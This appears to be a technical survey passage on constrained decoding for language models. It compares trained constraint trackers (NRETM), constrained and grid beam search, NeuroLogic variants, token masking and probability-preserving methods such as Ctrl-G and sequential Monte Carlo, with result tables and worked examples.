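Inflected forms count as mentions, so "sharpening" covers "sharpen". Wang and colleagues tried two versions of the rule. The plain version has one Copy predicate per concept, such as Copy(stand). The longer version joins all of a concept's forms with OR, as in Copy(stand) ∨ Copy(stands) ∨ Copy(stood), so the program also reacts when the model writes "stood".

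| Model | Concepts covered (preprint) | Concepts covered (conference) | CIDEr (preprint) | CIDEr (conference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 94.0% | 92.7% | 159.5 | 159.4 |
| with NRETM, plain rule | 95.6% | 94.6% | 164.4 | 163.8 |
| with NRETM, all forms listed | 99.3% | 99.5% | 169.8 | 167.7 |
| with grid beam search | 100% | 100% | 110.7 | 110.7 |
| T5-Large | 93.9% | 94.6% | 163.6 | 170.3 |
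| with NRETM, plain rule | 93.9% | 97.8% | 167.3 | 173.4 |
| with NRETM, all forms listed | 99.4% | 99.2% | 175.0 | 175.3 |
| with NeuroLogic decoding | not tested | 99.0% | not tested | 169.7 |

In the preprint, tracking the plain rule did not improve T5-Large's coverage, and the whole gain came from listing the forms. In the conference version, the plain rule accounts for 3.2 of the 4.6 points that T5-Large gained, but only 1.9 of the 6.8 points that T5-Base gained. It is therefore unclear how much the wording of the rule contributes. The table also has only one score per model size for T5 without a tracker, with no separate score for T5 reading the longer rule, so the step from the plain rule to the longer one changes the input text as well as the tracking.

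The conference figures reverse another of the preprint's conclusions, that listing the forms and adding NRETM each raise the CIDEr score more than using a larger model does. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues calculated that listing the forms raised the score by 6.55 points on average, adding NRETM by 4.3, and moving from T5-Base to T5-Large by 4.06. The same calculation with the conference figures gives 2.9 points for listing the forms, about 3.8 for NRETM and 9.4 for the larger model. The conference version doesn't repeat the claim.

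The CommonGen results are also weak evidence that NRETM is better than simpler trackers, because Mention Flags had already covered 99.6% of the concepts. Only the story task required anything that Mention Flags can't represent.

For this task, Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the training keywords with random ones, which tested how much it matters that the training texts satisfy their rules. With 5% replaced, the share of concepts that NRETM included fell from 99.2% to 96.5%. With 25% replaced, NRETM included 92.4% and plain T5 included 91.3%. With 50% replaced, NRETM fell to 87.4% and T5 to 66.7%.

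### The price of a perfect score

Grid beam search reached 100% on T5-Base. It sorts the partial sentences in a beam search by how many required words they contain, so that those with more remain candidates. However, it lowered the score on CIDEr, a 2015 measure first used for image captions.

CIDEr compares a sentence with several that people wrote for the same input. It breaks each sentence into sequences of one to four words and gives each sequence a weight, which is higher if the sequence is rare in the whole set of reference sentences. "A man" therefore counts for little and "sharpen a knife" for a lot. For sequences of n words, the score of a sentence c against m references s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>m</sub> is

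CIDEr<sub>n</sub>(c) = (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> cos(g<sub>n</sub>(c), g<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>j</sub>))

where g<sub>n</sub> is the list of weights for a sentence, and the cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they share no sequence. The final score averages the results for n from 1 to 4 and rescales them, which is why it can exceed 100.

With grid beam search, T5-Base's CIDEr score fell from about 159 to 110.7. Leaving out a concept usually lowers CIDEr, because the human sentences contain it. Grid beam search included every concept, so the rest of each sentence must have become much less like what people write. BLEU-1 also fell, from 71.3 to 58.6, but BLEU-4, which looks at sequences of up to four words, rose from 29.2 to 40.2. The two BLEU measures rarely diverge like that, so the BLEU-4 figure may be a misprint.

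Grid beam search was also slower, taking 84 minutes to complete the test set, compared with 2.27 minutes for T5-Base with NRETM and 1.05 minutes for plain T5-Base.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn such rules in training rather than have them imposed during decoding, but their own results weaken that conclusion. NeuroLogic decoding, which also needs no additional training, covered 99.0% of the concepts on T5-Large, against 99.2% for NRETM. Its CIDEr score was 169.7, close to plain T5-Large's 170.3 but below NRETM's 175.3. The heavy loss under grid beam search on this model therefore does not apply to decoding methods in general.

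The effect of forcing concepts into a sentence also depends on the underlying model. *DECIDER* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve decoding methods on CommonGen using GPT-2-large, without fine-tuning it for the task. Ordinary beam search covered 8.2% of the concepts and had a CIDEr score of 0.87, on a different scale from the one above. Grid beam search raised coverage to 96.3% and CIDEr to 11.44. Forcing the concepts in makes the sentences more like human ones when the model would otherwise miss nearly all of them, but it can do much more harm to the output of a fine-tuned T5 that already covers over 90%.

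### One translated sentence for each source sentence

The third task was translating TED talks with mBART, a multilingual model, under the rule that each source sentence should be translated once. The share of documents whose translation had as many sentences as the original rose from 98.7% to 100%. Wang and colleagues also report BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose from 23.8 to 24.9 for individual sentences and from 29.6 to 30.4 for whole documents.

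The flag is a more plausible source of most of the improvement than corrected sentence counts. Only 1.3% of documents originally had a wrong count, and even if those documents had contributed nothing to the original score, fixing them would add about 0.3 of the 1.1 points. The flag marks the source sentence that the decoder is currently translating and so helps it attend to the right part of the input. In one example in the preprint, the model without NRETM translates the same clause about carbon emissions twice and skips material that follows, while the version with NRETM covers more of that material.

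A wrong translation passes the program's check as easily as a right one. In another of the preprint's examples, a vegetarian surfer from Florida rides with rebels towards the battle of Jalalabad and swaps his black shoes for brown leather slippers. NRETM's translation replaces the rebels with "counter-insurgents", the destination with Florida and the shoes with jackets. Wang and colleagues call the sentence about the shoes accurate because it keeps the word "exchange", which the other model dropped.

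### How far the results reach

The big sentence-length result may somewhat overstate how much the tracker helps. Wang and colleagues froze the decoder's self-attention in both models to help them generalise, but a network needs self-attention to count its own output tokens. Plain T5 therefore had to learn exact lengths with its self-attention fixed, while NRETM received the count from outside. A T5 free to adjust all its layers might have done better than 15% or 18.5%, though no experiment measured by how much.

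The rules were also easier than those a user might invent. They came from existing stories, so when a rule's conditions were joined only by AND, someone had already met them all in a natural way. The rules never required a three-word sentence to contain a four-word phrase, or set lengths that would make a story awkward. The single test of a ban provides little evidence, because plain T5 already kept the banned phrase out of the sentence in 99.1% of stories.

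All six predicates concern words, order, counts or sentence boundaries, not meaning. The design also relies on cross-attention, so developers of a decoder-only model such as GPT would have to feed the flags in somewhere else. The T5 results may not carry over to such a model, because the version that joined the flags to the encoder's output performed badly.

The conference version links to public code, so others could repeat the experiments. Xu and colleagues cite NRETM as one of several methods with a customised model structure. They object that such methods often need to be fine-tuned again for a new domain. Their own system needs no additional training and uses logical rules to make suitable words more likely during decoding. They compare it only with other decoding methods and do not test rules about sentence length, the only kind on which NRETM had a large advantage.

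## Can beam search enforce the rules instead?

A model needs fine-tuning before it can use NRETM's flags. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and alter the search that picks the tokens. The search program tracks the constraints, and the network only supplies probabilities for the next token.

Ordinary beam search keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step. If a required word is improbable, a text that includes it now usually ranks below texts that don't, so the search discards that text. The same thing can happen at every later step. The remedy is to reserve places in the beam for texts that have already met some of their constraints.

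### Reserving places in the beam

*Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) presents a beam search that makes image captions mention objects a separate program has recognised in the picture. The search uses a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and new token. If the required words are "car" and "snow", the machine has four states: neither word used, only "car", only "snow", and both. Each state has its own beam of k texts. At every step the search extends all the texts, sorts the results by state, and keeps the k most probable in each. The finished text must come from the state in which both words have appeared. With C required words, each either used or unused, there are 2<sup>C</sup> states.

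*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced grid beam search, which groups texts only by how many required tokens they have covered. A text with only "car" and a text with only "snow" therefore share a group, and C required one-token words need just C + 1 groups. A three-token phrase adds three groups. Once a text has begun a required phrase, it can only continue that phrase, so phrases come out whole.

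Hokamp and Liu designed the method for translators who correct a machine's output. They simulated a translator who supplies up to three missing words in each of three rounds, and the BLEU score for English to German rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Part of that rise is automatic, because the supplied words came from the same human translation that BLEU uses for comparison. In a more realistic test, a program extracted a list of technical terms from other translations of software texts. Requiring those terms raised BLEU by about 2 points for German and French and by almost 14 for Portuguese.

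Grid beam search still does more work for every added constraint. Dynamic beam allocation, from Post and Vilar's *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), keeps a single beam of k texts and divides its places among the C + 1 groups. For five required one-token words and k = 10, the beam size that Hokamp and Liu used, the costs are:

| Method | Groups | Most partial texts kept per step | Network calls per step grow with |
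|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 1 | 10 | k |
| Constrained beam search | 32 | 320 | k × 2<sup>C</sup> |
| Grid beam search | 6 | 60 | k × C |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 6, sharing one beam | 10 | k |

With ten required words, constrained beam search would need 1,024 states and grid beam search 11 groups.

### Why the easy words come first

The saving introduces a bias toward common words. In grid beam search, a text that has used a common required word competes for a place with a text that has used a rare one, and the first usually wins because it has the higher probability. According to *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026), the early groups therefore fill up with texts that have used only the common words, and the search has to fit in the rare ones at the end. Constrained beam search avoids this bias because its texts compete only with texts that have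 used exactly the same required words.

A required word left until the end of a sentence may not fit there naturally. For example, given the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape" (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021, *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*).

Papay and Klinger correct the bias by changing how texts in a group compare with one another. Instead of ranking a text h by its probability P(h), they rank it by

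ln P(h) − C(h)

where C(h) estimates the cost of the required words still missing. When each constraint is a single token, C(h) is the sum of −ln p over the missing words, with p the average probability of each word as the next token. Suppose the required words are "dog" and "scrub". One text has used "dog" and has probability 0.02, and another has used "scrub" and has probability 0.0004, so ordinary grid beam search ranks the first far higher. But the first text still needs "scrub", while the second needs only "dog". If "scrub" has an average probability of 0.0001 and "dog" of 0.01, the new ranking compares 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 with 0.0004 × 0.01 = 0.000004, and the second text wins. (The numbers are invented.) Papay and Klinger report that this version finds texts with higher probability than grid beam search does, while the number of network calls still grows only linearly with the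 number of constraints.

### NeuroLogic decoding

NeuroLogic decoding, the 2020 method from Lu and colleagues, keeps a single beam but groups texts by which constraints they have met, not by how many. It also accepts a wider range of rules, namely any AND of ORs over required and banned phrases. The aim is to find the text y that maximises

P(y | x) − λ′ Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − C<sub>i</sub>)

where x is the input, C<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the text satisfies clause i and 0 if it does not, and λ′ is a large penalty. A text that violates two clauses loses 2λ′. No program could score every possible text, so the search only approximates this aim. At the end it returns the best-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses. If the search found no text with all the required words, an incomplete one comes out.

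During the search, a program labels each clause with its current state, including whether later text can still change it. A clause such as ¬costs ∨ euros can change state twice, unlike a plain ban or requirement. It starts satisfied because "costs" has not appeared. If "costs" appears, the clause becomes unsatisfied but repairable, and adding "euros" then satisfies it permanently. Each step of the search uses these labels in three operations.

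Pruning removes every text with a permanently violated clause, such as a text that contains a banned word. It also removes texts outside the top α by probability or the top β by number of satisfied clauses, where the user sets α and β.

Each group contains the texts that have permanently satisfied the same set of clauses. With C clauses, there can be up to 2<sup>C</sup> groups, as in constrained beam search, but here they all share k places in the beam.

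Selecting ranks the texts within each group by the score

s = P + λ · max(|â| / |a|)

where P is the model's probability for the text, a is a required phrase that is still missing, and â is the part of it that the text has just produced. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "apple", the fraction is one half. The search then visits the groups in turn, starting with the one that has the highest score, and takes the best remaining text from each until the beam is full.

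Here is an invented example with k = 3 and λ = 0.1. The text must contain "apple tree", must contain "dog" or "dogs", and must not contain "bridge". It begins "Under the", and α and β are large enough to remove nothing.

| Text after step 1 | Probability | Score | Clauses permanently satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the bridge | 0.20 | none | none | Pruned |
| Under the table | 0.15 | 0.15 | none | Kept, first place |
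| Under the old | 0.10 | 0.10 | none | Dropped |
| Under the apple | 0.06 | 0.11 | none | Kept, third place |
| Under the dog | 0.01 | 0.01 | "dog" | Kept, second place |

The search takes "Under the table" from the larger group, then "Under the dog" from its own group, and fills the last place from the larger group again. "Under the apple" ranks above "Under the old" there because it gets a credit of 0.05 for containing half of "apple tree". Ordinary beam search would have kept "Under the bridge", "Under the table" and "Under the old".

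| Text after step 2 | Probability | Score | Clauses permanently satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the apple tree | 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 0.048 | "apple tree" | Kept, first place |
| Under the table a | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.045 | none | Kept, second place |
| Under the table sat | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.030 | 0.030 | none | Dropped |
| Under the dog was | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.003 | "dog" | Kept, third place |

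"Under the apple tree" can now continue with "a dog slept". One weakness is that an odd text takes one of the three places only because it already contains "dog".

The main test was CommonGen, with a GPT-2 Large model that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. The table takes the scores of the constrained methods from the follow-up by Lu, Welleck and colleagues, who also asked people to rate 100 outputs of each method on a three-point scale. (The CIDEr scores are on a different scale from those for NRETM.)

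| Search | Concepts covered | CIDEr | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 82.2% | 13.4 | not tested |
| Constrained beam search | 97.6% | 12.9 | 2.23 |
| Grid beam search | 97.4% | 11.7 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5% | 12.4 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 14.7 | 2.50 |

All four constrained methods cover almost the same share of concepts, so they differ mainly in the sentences they build around those concepts. Constrained beam search does better than grid beam search, which is to be expected if competition between easy and hard words is harmful. NeuroLogic is the only one of the four to beat ordinary beam search on CIDEr.

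With about four concepts per input, 97.7% coverage would mean that about 91% of sentences included every concept, if the misses were independent.

Search can also make up for a lack of fine-tuning. GPT-2 without fine-tuning covered 8.3% of the concepts with ordinary beam search and 96.0% with NeuroLogic. With NeuroLogic, its CIDEr score was 13.6, slightly above that of the fine-tuned model with ordinary beam search.

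Lu and colleagues also tested many bans at once. A model had to write a recipe that used all the given ingredients, nine on average, and no others. NeuroLogic raised the share of given ingredients used from 86.5% to 95.8% and cut extra ingredients from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number given. This was a much harder test of bans than NRETM's, which the plain model passed almost every time.

### Estimating what comes next

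NeuroLogic's grouping stops texts with easy words from crowding out texts with hard ones, but within a group, the score still depends only on the text so far. Suppose the text must still include "snow", and the model gives "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word. Neither word satisfies a constraint, so NeuroLogic ranks "summer" higher, even though "snow" will then be much harder to fit in.

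NeuroLogic A\*esque, named after the A\* search algorithm, lets the model continue each candidate text for a few tokens and checks how probable the missing phrases become along the way. It adds this term to the score:

λ<sub>2</sub> · max<sub>a</sub> log p(a occurs within the next ℓ tokens)

The maximum runs over the missing phrases a, ℓ is the length of the continuation, and λ<sub>2</sub> sets the weight of the estimate. The method sets p to the phrase's probability at its most favourable position in the continuation. As an invented example, suppose "summer" has probability 0.3 and "winter" 0.1, and "snow" reaches a probability of 0.001 after "summer" and 0.05 after "winter". With λ<sub>2</sub> = 1, adding the logarithms amounts to comparing 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 with 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so "winter" scores higher.

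Because the estimate takes a maximum, it includes only the most reachable missing phrase and can leave out a second one that will be very hard to place. Papay and Klinger's cost includes every missing word but ignores the context, so it would not distinguish "summer" from "winter".

On CommonGen with the fine-tuned GPT-2, looking ahead hardly changed coverage (97.8%, against 97.7% for NeuroLogic) but raised CIDEr from 14.7 to 15.2 and the human rating from 2.50 to 2.59. Without fine-tuning, CIDEr rose from 14.4 to 15.6 and the rating from 2.50 to 2.70. Given the words "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the new method wrote "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw". Coverage improved most, from 90.6% to 100%, when GPT-2 without fine-tuning had to write a question containing given keywords.

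Looking ahead takes extra computation because each candidate needs its own continuation. Looking five tokens ahead takes about five more runs of the network per candidate. Lu, Welleck and colleagues publish no running times, but to limit computation, they tried only the least demanding kind of continuation on CommonGen without fine-tuning. Looking more than five to seven tokens ahead brought no further improvement, probably because guesses about distant text are unreliable.

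### Favouring related words

Xu and colleagues designed DECIDER to address a different problem. A search that rewards only the required words tends to use them as soon as it can, which makes the sentence worse. Given the words "bike", "ride", "sidewalk" and "wheel", NeuroLogic wrote of a woman riding "a wheeled bike", which people rarely say because all bikes have wheels.

DECIDER therefore also favours words that could lead up to a required one. Its rule for CommonGen selects a word if it is a missing concept or has a link to one in ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations. If "classroom" is missing, the rule selects "learning" too. A program gives every word v in the vocabulary a truth value I(v) between 0 and 1, and DECIDER changes the model's raw score z(v) to

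z(v) + α · I(v) · P(v)

where P(v) is the word's original probability and α sets the strength of the rule. With α = 10 and I(v) = 1, a word with probability 0.2 gains 2 points, which multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A word with probability 0.001 gains 0.01, which changes almost nothing. The rule thus promotes words that already fit the sentence and leaves implausible ones alone. DECIDER shifts the model's attention to earlier words and to the required words in the same way.

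The shift alone does not ensure that the required words appear, so the search also reserves places for them (4 out of 20 on CommonGen). With an untrained GPT-2 Large, DECIDER covered 97.1% of the concepts and scored 15.24 on CIDEr, compared with 96.7% and 14.24 for NeuroLogic. Human raters found its sentences more informative (2.21 out of 3, against 1.68) but hardly better written (2.21 against 2.16). Xu and colleagues did not compare it with A\*esque, which had similar scores on CommonGen with an untrained GPT-2.

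### When rules forbid words

Requiring some words and forbidding others in the same search causes a further problem. Zetsu, Arase and Kajiwara (2024), in *Edit-Constrained Decoding for Sentence Simplification*, wanted a model to replace difficult words with easier ones, such as "artisans" with "craftsmen". Earlier work had treated this as banning "artisans" and requiring "craftsmen". Almost any next word satisfies the ban, so a text can satisfy many bans before it includes a single required word, and the search may then rate a short, empty sentence as a good solution.

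The search used by Zetsu and colleagues penalizes the banned word "artisans" only at steps where it is among the candidates for the next word. It rewards "craftsmen" only if "artisans" is a candidate at the same step, so that one word replaces the other.

They tested this on BART-base, a small model with an encoder and a decoder, using the edits people had made in reference simplifications. On Turk, a collection of simplified Wikipedia sentences, the share of substitutions carried out rose from 17.9% to 55.3%. Deletions rose from 82.0% to 89.9%, and insertions stayed at about 92%. Linking each ban to its replacement may have mattered more than the easy credit for avoiding banned words, since substitutions improved most. That credit probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because it adds the same amount to nearly every candidate's score.

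In practice nobody has the reference edits, so a program must predict them. On Turk, only 23.2% of its predicted substitutions were right. Better enforcement helped little when so many of the rules were wrong, and the new method's lead on SARI, a score for simplification, fell from 4.7 points to 0.4.

### Search compared with a trained tracker

| | Trained tracker (NRETM) | Constrained search |
|---|---|---|
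| Training | Fine-tuning on texts with matching rules | None, though a fine-tuned model often gives better sentences |
| Speed | About twice the time of the plain model on CommonGen | From about the cost of ordinary beam search (NeuroLogic) to many times more (constrained beam search, A\*esque) |
| Rules tested | Words, order, sentence position, length, stop words | Mostly words and phrases to include or avoid |
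| Fluency | Slightly better than the plain model on CommonGen | Worse with grid beam search, better with NeuroLogic on GPT-2 |

For required and banned words, search seems more practical. It matches the tracker's coverage without training, and a user can change the rule with each request. However, NeuroLogic's predicates test only whether a phrase occurs, so they cannot express a length rule such as "the second sentence has 15 words". Constrained beam search could in principle enforce this rule, because a finite-state machine can count to 15, but it would have to keep a separate count for every combination of required words. The experiments above do not test search on sentence length, where NRETM had its large advantage.

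The published results for NeuroLogic, A\*esque and DECIDER come mostly from GPT-2 and other models of that generation. Zetsu and colleagues leave larger language models to future work. In 2026, Papay and Klinger still describe constrained and grid beam search as widely used, and grid beam search as the more popular of the two, but they name prompting as the most common way to make a model's output meet a requirement. They argue that prompting is enough if the model understands language well, the instructions are easy to follow, and an occasional failure does no harm. Prompting also works for people who can only send text to a hosted model, while every search in this family needs the model's probabilities at each step.

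Models that reason before answering can use that reasoning to plan how to meet the constraints, which the search would otherwise have to do. Papay and Klinger also point to a 2025 method in which the model first reasons without restriction, then writes its answer under a grammar that permits only tokens of the right form.

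## Can a rule be guaranteed without distorting the text?

NeuroLogic can return a text that breaks a rule if its search finds nothing better, and NRETM only makes violations less likely. This is often not enough when another program has to read the output, because one missing bracket can make all of it unreadable. The usual remedy is token masking. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This enforces the rule, but it also changes how often the model produces each valid text.

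### How token masking works

Suppose the output must be a JSON object with a single field, "x", whose value is a positive whole number. An automaton, which is a finite-state machine like the one in constrained beam search, can track the text:

| State | Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | `{` |
| 2 | `{` | `"x"` |
| 3 | `{"x"` | `:` |
| 4 | `{"x":` | A digit from 1 to 9 |
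| 5 | `{"x":7` | Any digit, or `}` |
| 6 | `{"x":7}` | The end marker |

If, in state 4, the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6, "7" 0.3 and "8" 0.1, the mask removes "seven" and rescales "7" to 0.75 and "8" to 0.25.

JSON objects can also contain other objects, to any depth. An automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. For such formats, the program uses a context-free grammar and a parser. The grammar is a set of rules for building larger units out of smaller ones, and the parser keeps a stack of the units still open.

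Checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more at each step would be slow. Tokens also rarely match the units of a grammar, since one token may contain half a keyword, or a quotation mark and a colon. Structured-output engines therefore do much of the work in advance. Outlines compiles the rule into an automaton and lists the tokens permitted in each state before generation starts. XGrammar and SynCode, which handle grammars, also prepare masks beforehand. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents GreatGramma, an engine that makes these preparations 17.71 times faster than earlier engines. The paper also reports that other engines often crash or produce incorrect outputs, so in practice the guarantee depends on the software being correct.

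Masking now adds little to the running time. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.83 milliseconds per token with masking and 1.69 without, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like constrained search, masking needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out using it with OpenAI's hosted models for that reason. But providers can apply the mask themselves, and OpenAI's interface now does so.

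Even when the software is correct, ordinary masking can still leave the output incomplete. It permits a token if the text could still be completed validly, however long the completion, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its token limit. Dang and colleagues gave the model 128 tokens to write a function call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments. With masking and 16 candidate texts for each request, 95.4% of the JSON calls were valid.

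They close the gap by working backwards from the token limit to calculate, for each state of the automaton, whether the remaining tokens are enough to reach a valid ending. If only one token remains while the model is writing the number in the example above, the program permits `}` but no more digits. With this change, all the function calls were valid, and generation took 10% longer than with no constraint.

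### How masking changes the probabilities

For example, a model might write two tokens, each either A or B. The first is A with probability 0.9. The second is B with probability 0.01 if the first is A, and 0.9 if the first is B. The rule is that the second token must be B.

Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask removes neither, and the model starts with A 90% of the time. The mask then leaves only B for the second token.

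| Text | Model's own probability | Share of the valid texts | Frequency under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 9.1% | 90% |
| BB | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.099 = 90.9% | 10% |

Without masking, the model writes BB ten times as often as AB, but with masking it writes AB nine times as often as BB. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines output as undistorted if the rule preserves the relative probabilities of valid texts, so that a valid text ten times as probable as another without the rule is still ten times as probable with it.

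Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1. Eight of these strings end in 1, so the model could have satisfied both the request and the grammar. Under masking, only 30% of its strings ended in 1. About half the time it started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

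Distortion can also produce nonsense. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) required a sentence to end with "in the park". A masking tool called guidance produced a text ending "an heavily secured.in the park". The mask didn't affect the earlier words, because the phrase can follow any beginning, and then it forced the phrase in where it didn't fit.

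### The correct rule

To avoid the distortion, the program must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text will still satisfy the rule if the model continues freely from there. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the result as

p(v | text, rule) = p(v | text) · h(text + v) / h(text)

where v is the next token and h is the chance that a free continuation satisfies the rule. In the two-token example, h is 0.01 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.099 at the start. The corrected probability of starting with A is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9.1%, as it should be. Masking amounts to replacing h with 1 whenever it is above zero, which treats an almost hopeless beginning like a promising one.

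h is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every valid continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> continuations to consider. For simpler models, a program can share most of the work between continuations. But a transformer's next-token probabilities depend on the entire preceding text, so two continuations that differ in only one early word need separate runs of the network.

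Rejection sampling is an exact method that avoids calculating h. It generates whole texts without any constraint and discards the invalid ones. In the two-token example it needs about ten attempts per valid text, which is acceptable, but for a strict grammar and a long text it may almost never succeed. Other methods estimate h or correct for its absence.

### Estimating the future with a simpler model

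GeLaTo, a 2023 method, estimates h with a hidden Markov model (HMM), a much simpler text generator. At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state determines the probability of each token. The next state depends only on the current one, so the current state contains everything about the past that affects later tokens, which makes the sum tractable.

GeLaTo handled only required keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G, by Zhang and colleagues, accepts any rule in the form of an automaton. A user can combine automata in the same way as predicates, with AND, OR and NOT, although the result may have a great many states. Ctrl-G first trains an HMM on texts sampled from the language model, so that the HMM imitates it. A program then works backwards from the end of the text and calculates

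b<sub>t</sub>(z, s) = Σ<sub>z′</sub> p(z′ | z) Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x | z′) b<sub>t+1</sub>(z′, δ(s, x))

Here b<sub>t</sub>(z, s) is the chance of ending with a valid text if the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. The sums run over the next hidden state z′ and the next token x, and δ(s, x) is the automaton's state after that token. At the last position, b is 1 if the automaton is in a state that counts as valid and 0 otherwise.

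As an invented example, suppose the text must contain "snow" and the HMM has two hidden states, "winter" and "summer". It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The winter state produces "snow" with probability 0.2 and the summer state with probability 0.01. If one token remains and the HMM is in the winter state, the chance of "snow" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.181. From the summer state it is 0.029. If two tokens remain, the chance from the winter state is

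0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.181) + 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.029) = 0.314

In each bracket, the first term covers "snow" appearing now and the second covers it appearing later. The second term reuses the numbers for one remaining token, so each extra token adds the same amount of work. Without that reuse, the number of continuations to compute would multiply at every step.

During generation, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate of the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule. If no valid completion fits within the length limit, that estimate is exactly zero, so the rule holds even if the HMM imitates the language model poorly. Errors in the HMM affect only how often each valid text appears.

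GeLaTo and Ctrl-G, both using GPT-2 Large without keyword training, included every concept in every sentence on CommonGen. Their CIDEr scores were 15.5 and 16.2, compared with 15.6 for NeuroLogic A\*esque. Zhang and colleagues credit Ctrl-G's higher score to its larger HMM. FUDGE, an earlier method, estimates h with a trained neural classifier and offers no guarantee. It included all the concepts in 47.0% of its sentences.

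In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked models to continue a story or insert a passage into it. In the hardest settings, the new text had to include one to three given phrases and have a word count within a given range. They used TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion. Human raters who didn't know the rules scored quality from 1 to 5. The overall rate is the share of texts that satisfied the rules and scored above 3.

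| Task and system | Quality | Both rules satisfied | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, GPT-4 | 4.26 | 59% | 57% |
| Continuation, Ctrl-G | 3.96 | 100% | 90% |
| Insertion, GPT-4 | 3.10 | 27% | 14% |
| Insertion, Ctrl-G | 3.59 | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, as expected of a much larger model, but it broke the rules so often that Ctrl-G did far better overall. The experiment also tested the kind of length rule that the beam-search studies did not. GPT-4 received its rules only in the prompt, and its results provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

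The computation Ctrl-G needs per token grows in proportion to the number of links between the automaton's states and to the square of the number of hidden states in the HMM. The HMM used here had 32,768 hidden states. Each language model needs its own HMM, which can be reused for any number of rules.

### Keeping several weighted candidates

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion by writing k texts in parallel. After each token, a program gives every partial text a weight, then draws k texts in proportion to the weights, so some disappear and others continue in several copies. If a mask restricts the choice of tokens, the weight is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens, so a text gets a low weight when the model gave most of its probability to forbidden ones.

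With ten candidates in the two-token example, about nine start with A and one with B. The model gives the permitted second token a probability of 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The single BB has a weight of 0.9 against a combined 0.09 for the nine copies of AB, or 90.9% of the total, which is its correct share. However, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten candidates starts with B, in which case reweighting cannot recover BB. The result becomes reliable only as the number of candidates grows.

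Dang and colleagues reduce the number of candidates needed by suggesting better tokens in the first place. They tested ordinary masking, masking that takes the token limit into account, and a version that adds an HMM as Ctrl-G does. On Spider, a set of questions that a model must turn into database queries, the share of queries that returned the right result was:

| Source of the tokens | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
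|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking with a token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM and token limit | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from having more candidates. With eight candidates, the HMM adds almost nothing to the version with a token limit. On function calls, the largest HMM reached 70.5% accuracy with four candidates, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking with sixteen. But that HMM makes each token about ten times slower than unconstrained generation, so if computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, four candidates with the HMM would take more computation than sixteen with ordinary masking.

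### Learning from dead ends

Park and colleagues use "grammar-aligned decoding" for the problem of satisfying a grammar while preserving the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. Their method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, with h set to 1 for every beginning that could lead to a valid text. After each complete sample, it uses the model's probabilities along that path to lower the estimates of h there.

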